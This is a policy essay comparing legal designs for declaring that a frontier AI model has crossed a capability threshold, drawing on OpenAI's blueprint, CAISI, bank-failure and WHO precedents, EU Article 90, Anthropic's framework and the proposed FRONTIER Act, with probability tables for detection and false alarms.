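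Referral weakens both incentives, because neither the developer nor the first reviewer can count on the second body being slow. It also takes up to 120 days, and the law still has to specify what happens if the second body misses its deadline. In the table, no crossing is declared if it does, so stalling still helps the developer. If a crossing were declared automatically instead, detection without stalling would be 83%, but false alarms would reach 18%.

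A law could also pause the review period when the reviewer asks for a record and resume it when the developer delivers, so that the developer couldn't use up the time by withholding evidence. A reviewer could abuse this by repeatedly asking for more records, so somebody would have to be able to reject unreasonable requests. The EU's AI Act deals with delay differently, by keeping a developer's duties in force while the Commission considers the rebuttal.

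### The deadline in OpenAI's blueprint

In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that silence should count in the developer's favour. If CAISI didn't finish its mandatory pre-release evaluation in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint doesn't specify the time limit or what happens if the developer caused the delay by providing access late.

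OpenAI's main reason is that a slow review shouldn't discourage iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive versions of a model and learning from how people use them. It also wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", so developers could still share models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review.

There is a good argument for a clause like this, because an agency without a deadline could block a release by never finishing. Recent events make this a practical concern. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head after four days in April, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If developers had needed an answer from CAISI before releasing anything, officials could have held up a company they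 disliked without making a case against it.

The main objection, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so it would be weakest when the agency was overloaded. CAISI couldn't block a release anyway, so its main leverage would be the embarrassment the developer would face from having to publish the findings. If CAISI ran out of time, there might be no findings to publish.

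Suppose CAISI can evaluate three models a month and has 30 days for each. If five developers submit models in the same month, two of them can release theirs unevaluated. Competing developers often release models close together, and a developer that expected a bad result could time its submission to match its rivals'.

CAISI has some capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that it had completed more than 40 assessments by May, including some of unreleased models. But its British counterpart has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies didn't publish, but the comparison suggests that it would struggle with a mandatory review of every leading model.

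More money would help. A draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that hiring experts and building classified computing facilities would strain a budget of this size more than running the tests. Congress has also been slow. The draft was split into 11 bills, and none of those that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

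The institute suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension if it misses the deadline. In the example, an extra 30 days would let CAISI finish the two leftover models, provided that few new ones arrived. But if five models arrived every month and CAISI could handle only three, the backlog would grow by two a month and eventually become too large to clear within any fixed extension. The law would then need a different final rule, such as referring models to a certified private evaluator that CAISI had approved in advance.

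By September, OpenAI was asking for more. That month Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requirements. A gate could be much stronger than the June proposal if the evaluator could block deployment, but then it would matter even more how the rules treat silence.

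### Three keys in one weekend

A decision that requires several keys need not be slow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits up to $250,000, must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave larger depositors with losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures*, an exception for cases that threaten the whole financial system requires a written recommendation from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The Treasury Secretary must then approve it after consulting the President.

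Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023 and Signature Bank failed that Sunday. According to a timeline from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve started work on a recommendation on Saturday. On Sunday the Federal Reserve's board met at 1.30 p.m., the FDIC's board voted between 5.00 and 5.20, and the Treasury Secretary gave her approval at 5.56. Both boards voted unanimously, and the three bodies announced the decision at 6.15.

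The formal approvals took less than five hours because the agencies had prepared the case together, exchanging drafts and analysis throughout the weekend. The law already specified which bodies had to agree and what they had to find. The agencies also shared a deadline, since more depositors might try to withdraw their money when banks opened on Monday. None of the key-holders stood to gain from waiting, and the banks that would later pay for the guarantee through a special charge did not hold a key.

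Unlike those banks, an AI developer facing a ban may hold a key itself under a two-key rule, and under most other rules it controls the records that the reviewers need. A faster pace of research also doesn't force a quick decision the way a bank run does, so reviewers can always convince themselves that another month of data would help.

Working together probably made the agencies' judgements less independent. If staff at one agency had overstated the danger in a shared draft, the others could easily have repeated the mistake, so the three approvals may have provided little more assurance than one. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with such broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", and notes that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation. The FDIC estimates that the guarantee cost $16.7 billion. In a 2025 follow-up, GAO found that the decision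 likely helped prevent further instability, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

The same regulators had been much slower when they could act alone. GAO found that the FDIC had told Signature in 2019 to fix its planning for a cash shortage, and the problem was still unresolved when the bank failed. The FDIC didn't lower the bank's overall rating until the day before the failure. It didn't need the Treasury's approval for that downgrade, so waiting for agreement can't explain the delay, which GAO blames on a lack of urgency.

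This comparison suggests that a pressing deadline can matter more than the number of keys. An AI law could create such a deadline by making a declaration automatic on a fixed date unless the bodies had decided otherwise. The bodies could also save time by agreeing in advance on the forms, the access and the meaning of each test result, which they could do without sharing their conclusions.

### A tie-breaker at the WHO

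Two bodies that have both answered on time may still disagree. The World Health Organization (WHO) lets one person end such a disagreement. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. He must consider an expert committee's advice, information from affected countries, the legal criteria, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic.

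The committee first considered the mpox outbreak, then called monkeypox, in June 2022. According to WHO's press conference transcript (2022), 11 members thought it was not an emergency and three thought it was. The committee agreed to advise against declaring an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. Reported cases then rose from 3,040 to more than 16,000 in about a month.

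The committee met again on Thursday 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members taking part, according to the meeting report from WHO (2022). This time nine opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros called the split very close and said that he had to act "as a tie-breaker". He declared an emergency that Saturday. A journalist at the press conference said he believed this was the first such declaration without the committee's recommendation, and WHO's emergencies chief, Mike Ryan, agreed.

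With a 9–6 split, a committee deciding by majority would have refused. Ryan argued that Tedros had not gone against the committee, because it had failed to reach a consensus. That is a fair account of the procedure, since the committee gives advice and doesn't formally vote. But it also means that Tedros could accept an 11–3 split as the committee's answer and treat a 9–6 split as no answer, although nobody had set the dividing line in advance.

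His decision gained some support in October, when the committee agreed by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). The emergency lasted until 11 May 2023, as WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* records. The committee had three more months of evidence by October, so its agreement doesn't prove that the six members had been right in July. But cases had multiplied fivefold between the first two meetings, which shows the value of being able to decide without waiting for everybody to agree.

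One person's judgement was also easier to accept because Tedros was issuing recommendations to countries, on matters such as surveillance, vaccines and travel. An official who could respond to a split vote by stopping a company from using its best model would need tighter limits.

An AI law could give the tie-breaker a vote only when two other bodies had filed different answers. If all three were as accurate as the bodies in the earlier examples, this rule would detect 89.6% of crossings and raise false alarms in 0.73% of reviews, the same as a 2-of-3 rule. It would usually need two reviews instead of three, but it would be slower because the tie-breaker would start only after the others had finished. If reviews took 60 days on average, a decision on a model that had crossed would take about 109 days, compared with 69 if all three had started together.

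## Designs that start easily and need agreement to last

If two bodies take two months to agree that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can use that model to build the next one in the meantime. A mixed design lets one body restrict the model immediately for a short time, and the restriction continues only if others agree.

A legislature writing such a rule must decide who can start a restriction, what applies while the others check, who must confirm it, and when it lapses if unconfirmed. An AI law could let one party start a restriction alone, as the Iran snapback did, but, unlike the snapback, have it apply immediately and end unless others support it.

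### Thirty days on one body's word

Suppose any one of three outside bodies can impose a 30-day ban on a developer using a model to build its successor, and the ban continues after that only if at least two of the three find a crossing. As before, each body detects 80% of crossings, raises a false alarm in 5% of reviews, and errs independently of the others. All three review the developer every quarter and answer within the 30 days. The most important assumption is that each body keeps its first judgement even if another declares a crossing.

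| Bodies that say yes | What happens | If the model has crossed | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No ban | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| One | The ban lapses after 30 days | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| Two or three | The ban continues | 89.6% | 0.73% |

The false alarm rate therefore falls from 14.3% of reviews when a ban starts to 0.73% after confirmation. The detection rate also falls, from 99.2% to 89.6%. In nearly one in ten crossings, only one body notices, so the ban ends after a month even though the model has crossed the threshold.

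Over three years of quarterly reviews without a crossing, we should expect about 1.6 mistaken bans that lapse (12 × 13.5%), totaling about 49 days. There is also an 8% chance that two bodies confirm at least one false alarm, and that ban would last longer. If a single body could impose a ban until the next quarterly review without confirmation, the expected total would be about 156 days.

If the first body to report says yes, the chance of a crossing rises from 10% to 64%. A ban is then worthwhile even if the other two bodies have not yet answered and a miss is only 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If the second body says no, the chance falls to 27%, and if the third also says no, it falls to 7%, at which point even 49 days of restriction looks hard to justify. The law should therefore end the ban as soon as two bodies have said no, which would also bring the mistaken restriction below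 49 days.

Thirty days may be too short for the confirming bodies. Suppose reviews take 60 days on average, vary as widely as in the earlier example of delay, and would eventually lead all three bodies to find the crossing. After the first yes, the next takes another 30 days on average, so it often arrives too late.

| Length of the first ban | A second yes arrives in time | Mistaken restriction over three years |
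|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 49 days |
| 60 days | 86% | 97 days |
| 90 days | 95% | 146 days |

The last column assumes that nobody ends a mistaken ban early. With a 30-day ban, 37% of these correct declarations would lapse only because the second body was slow. A late confirmation could restart the ban, but the developer would have the model back in the meantime. Speeding up the reviews would be better than lengthening the ban.

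The confirmation stage removes fewer mistaken bans when the bodies share evidence. It would remove 95% of them if the bodies erred independently, but 70% if the correlation between their verdicts were 0.5.

### Repeat bans and pressure to confirm

A body that can start a ban alone could do so repeatedly. If an alarmist evaluator, or one working for a rival, declared a crossing every quarter, the developer would be under restriction for 360 days in three years, even if nobody ever agreed. If the evaluator could declare again on the day a ban lapsed, the restriction would never end and the confirmation stage would be pointless.

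A law that only barred a second declaration based on the same facts would still allow a new one every few months, because developers release new versions that often and each version provides new facts. The law could instead require a body whose last declaration lapsed to find a co-signer before acting against the same developer again within a year. Each body acting alone could then keep a developer under an unconfirmed declaration for at most 30 days a year. However, an evaluator that raised a false alarm in January couldn't act alone on a real crossing in June.

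The confirming bodies may also feel pressure to go along. Once a ban is in force, a body that lets it lapse can expect blame if the model later causes harm, and probably much less blame for a few extra months of restriction. Suppose each body that found nothing has a 20% chance of switching to yes after another body declares. At least one of the two would switch in 36% of lone false alarms, and confirmed false alarms would rise from 0.73% of reviews to 5.6%, slightly more than if a single body decided. Detection would rise only from 89.6% to 93.1%.

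A body can honestly change its mind, since it may learn of a test it hadn't thought to run. Recording findings before comparing notes would help here too, and the law could require a body to explain in writing what new evidence changed its vote. The developer will press the other way throughout the 30 days, and a written record makes it harder for a body to give in to either side.

A mistaken ban will do some harm before it lapses. At $5 million a day, 49 days of mistaken bans over three years would cost a developer about $245 million, or more if a rival overtook it in the meantime. A public fund could compensate developers for bans that lapse. The declaring body should not pay, because it would then avoid declaring a crossing in doubtful cases. A milder first stage would also reduce the damage. For instance, the developer could keep selling the model and using it for safety research, but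 not use it to build a successor.

A quick start doesn't undo what happened before the declaration either. If a model doubled its developer's pace in January and no body noticed until June, the successor might already exist, and the ban would have to cover it too.

### Article 90 alerts

Under the EU's AI Act, one body raises the alert and another decides, but the alert itself doesn't restrict anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

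The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. It must first inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement. Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to respond to an alert or set a deadline for responding.

The panel can send an alert only if at least a simple majority of its members decide to, according to the 2025 implementing regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The majority is of all members rather than of votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If the panel had 60 members, an alert would need 31 votes, and it would fail with 25 in favor, 10 against and 25 abstaining. The regulation justifies the majority requirement by citing an alert's possible implications for the developer.

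The Commission can block any restriction by doing nothing, but the panel can't, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative under Article 52. If a single party could start the process, the majority vote would come at the end instead of the beginning. An alert by itself imposes no new duties, so a false one does little harm, especially if it stays confidential, and the panel can withdraw or correct it. A group of, say, five experts could reasonably have the right to send one. The Commission might get more bad alerts, but it would also hear about a crossing that most of the panel hadn't studied.

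### Anthropic's listed violations

In the June framework that proposed remedies for evaluator shopping, Anthropic also set out options for blocking dangerous models. A government agency would review what developers and independent evaluators publish, and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer or evaluator has not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
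- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. One optional safeguard, "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Another would require it to ask a court for every remedy. If catastrophe were imminent, a provisional remedy could take effect before the court ruled and expire after a set period unless the court upheld it. Anthropic doesn't suggest how long that period should be.

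Either the developer or the evaluator can supply the finding of risk, so this stage formally resembles an any-party trigger. But few developers will deploy a model and also publish a finding that it poses a significant risk of catastrophe. If the developer never does so, the evaluator must find the risk and the court must agree. That is a two-key rule, and with bodies as accurate as those in the example, it detects 64% of crossings even if the agency brings every case it can. The agency can block a case by not suing, and the developer and a qualified evaluator can together block one by finding no significant risk, even if the agency is very worried.

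The first three violations let the agency act without proof that a model is dangerous if the developer publishes nothing, hires a friend as its evaluator or keeps the evaluator away from its best model. But they also loosen the limit on the agency's discretion, because an agency that disliked a reassuring evaluation could claim that the evaluator hadn't had enough time.

It is less clear whether these powers reach a model that the developer uses only in-house. This matters most for AI research automation, which a company can do without releasing a model. The violation concerns models "as deployed", and the remedies refer to deployment and already-deployed models. Elsewhere, the framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally" and requires risk reports to cover the substantially riskier ones, so an agency could argue that internal use counts as deployment. The developer's lawyers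 would reply that blocking a deployment ordinarily means stopping a release. If the developer won, the agency could stop it from selling its next model but not from using its current model to build the next one.

The framework counts automated research as one of its four risks only where it could accelerate or amplify the dangers from biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. An evaluator that found a doubling of pace would still have to explain why the doubling created a significant risk of catastrophe. Risk reports are due only every six months at first, so a doubling inside the company could go unreported for six months.

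### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A bill now before Congress has a staged trigger that plainly covers internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It works in stages:

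- The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination, and it takes effect once the developer receives it. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the risk is too imminent.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
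- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis.
- The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

If the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40 and leaves five days to issue a final order. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order against substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. An order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on it or its outputs. It wouldn't cover a successor that the developer had already finished unless it named that model. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, twice the assumed cost of obeying the ban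 in the earlier example.

This design's weakness is that the same official starts and confirms the restriction. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and can appoint the officer who runs the hearing. A court can review the order only once it is final, except on constitutional grounds, and can overturn it only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. A second review by the same official may catch a careless mistake, but it repeats an error of judgement. To make the second stage an independent check, Congress could require CAISI or an evaluator to agree before an order becomes final.

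Evaluators do have a role at the start. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it. As with the EU's panel, the referral wouldn't restrict the model, and the Secretary wouldn't have to act.

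The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might have prevented the order against Fable 5, but the Commerce Department could have argued that its reason was foreign access.

| Rule | Who can start | What applies meanwhile | Who can block | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
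| Article 90 | A panel majority, or the Commission without it | No new restriction | The Commission | No deadline |
| Anthropic's framework with court enforcement | The agency, after a listed violation | No restriction, or a provisional remedy if the risk is imminent | The agency or the court | After a set period, if the remedy is provisional |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | The provisional order | The Secretary, and later a court | After 45 days, then every 90 days |

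### Do the federal bills name a declarant?

The FRONTIER Act designates someone to declare an imminent risk, but no one to declare that a model has reached a capability. The bill defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks or other crimes, or a model's escape from control. A doubling of research speed would justify a declaration only if someone showed that it made such an incident imminent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the bill lets the government see a lot but act only on large events. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many duties of the Under Secretary's office, which would advise on emergency orders as well as license every evaluator.

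The bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, which does not assign anyone to declare that a threshold has been crossed. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, CAISI would license private organisations to audit developers and assess their safety frameworks. The auditors could refer violations to federal or state attorneys general, who could take a developer to court for breaking its duties, regardless of its models' capabilities.

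Other bills come closer to a capability threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules and that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. This approval rule requires permission to deploy a system, rather than a declaration that the system has crossed a threshold.

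*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. How the criteria combine would matter as much as who applies them. If meeting any one were enough, somebody could argue that today's models already qualify, since they speed up research. If a model had to meet all of them, a dispute about one would prevent a declaration.

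A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have an Energy Department programme assess how likely AI systems are to reach superintelligence. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the programme would then recommend measures, possibly including nationalisation, so its finding wouldn't impose a restriction by itself. But developers would need the department's approval before deployment and would face a $1 million daily fine for skipping the process. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after an AI system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring also cite reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. To enforce that prohibition, someone would have to decide whether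 a model has that capability.

None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what form their AI effort will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### One dispute under each design

Suppose a developer's models gained 20 points on some index this year. The developer says they would have gained 12.5 points without AI's help, which makes the speed-up 1.6, so it denies that the threshold of 2 has been crossed. An independent evaluator puts the figure without AI at 8.7 points, which makes the speed-up 2.3, above the threshold. The regulator considers anything from 8 to 13.3 points plausible, so its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.5 to 2.5. All three hold keys under the mixed design.

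| Design | What happens at first | If the regulator stays unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-key, developer declares first | No ban, because the developer hasn't declared | No ban |
| Rebuttable, if the regulator must find a crossing | No ban | No ban |
| Rebuttable, if the law presumes a crossing at 20 points | Ban | The ban stays, because the developer hasn't disproved the crossing |
| Any-party | Ban | The ban stays |
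| Mixed | 30-day ban | The ban lapses |

The mixed design gives the regulator 30 days to look into the 12.5 and 8.7 points while the model can't be used for research. The regulator could ask for the computing records, or have some of the developer's staff repeat a set of research tasks without AI. But the developer knows the ban will lapse if it can keep the regulator unsure for 30 days, so the law would need to pause the 30-day period while the developer withholds records.

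The real rules would treat this dispute differently. Under Article 90, the evaluator could send its findings to the scientific panel, but the panel could send an alert only if a majority agreed. The Commerce Secretary could act on a preliminary determination, but only if the speed-up presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's framework, an unsure agency could sue on the evaluator's finding without settling the argument about pace, provided the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The court would also have to accept that the agency's powers cover internal use.

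When the evaluator reports a crossing and the developer denies it, the chance that the evaluator is right depends on whether the developer is honest. If the developer would deny a crossing whatever its tests showed, its denial is not evidence, and the evaluator's report raises the chance of a crossing from 10% to 64%. If the developer is honest and as accurate as the evaluator, the chance is only 27%. The regulator can't easily tell which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it has good reason to be unsure whether the threshold was crossed.

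A second independent evaluator would be more useful than the developer as the third key-holder. If the developer holds that key and is certain to say no, the ban can continue only if both the evaluator and the regulator say yes. Assuming the developer's denial is uninformative, a second evaluator in its place would have a 53% chance of also saying yes. That second yes would raise the probability of a crossing to 97% and keep the ban in force without the regulator's agreement.
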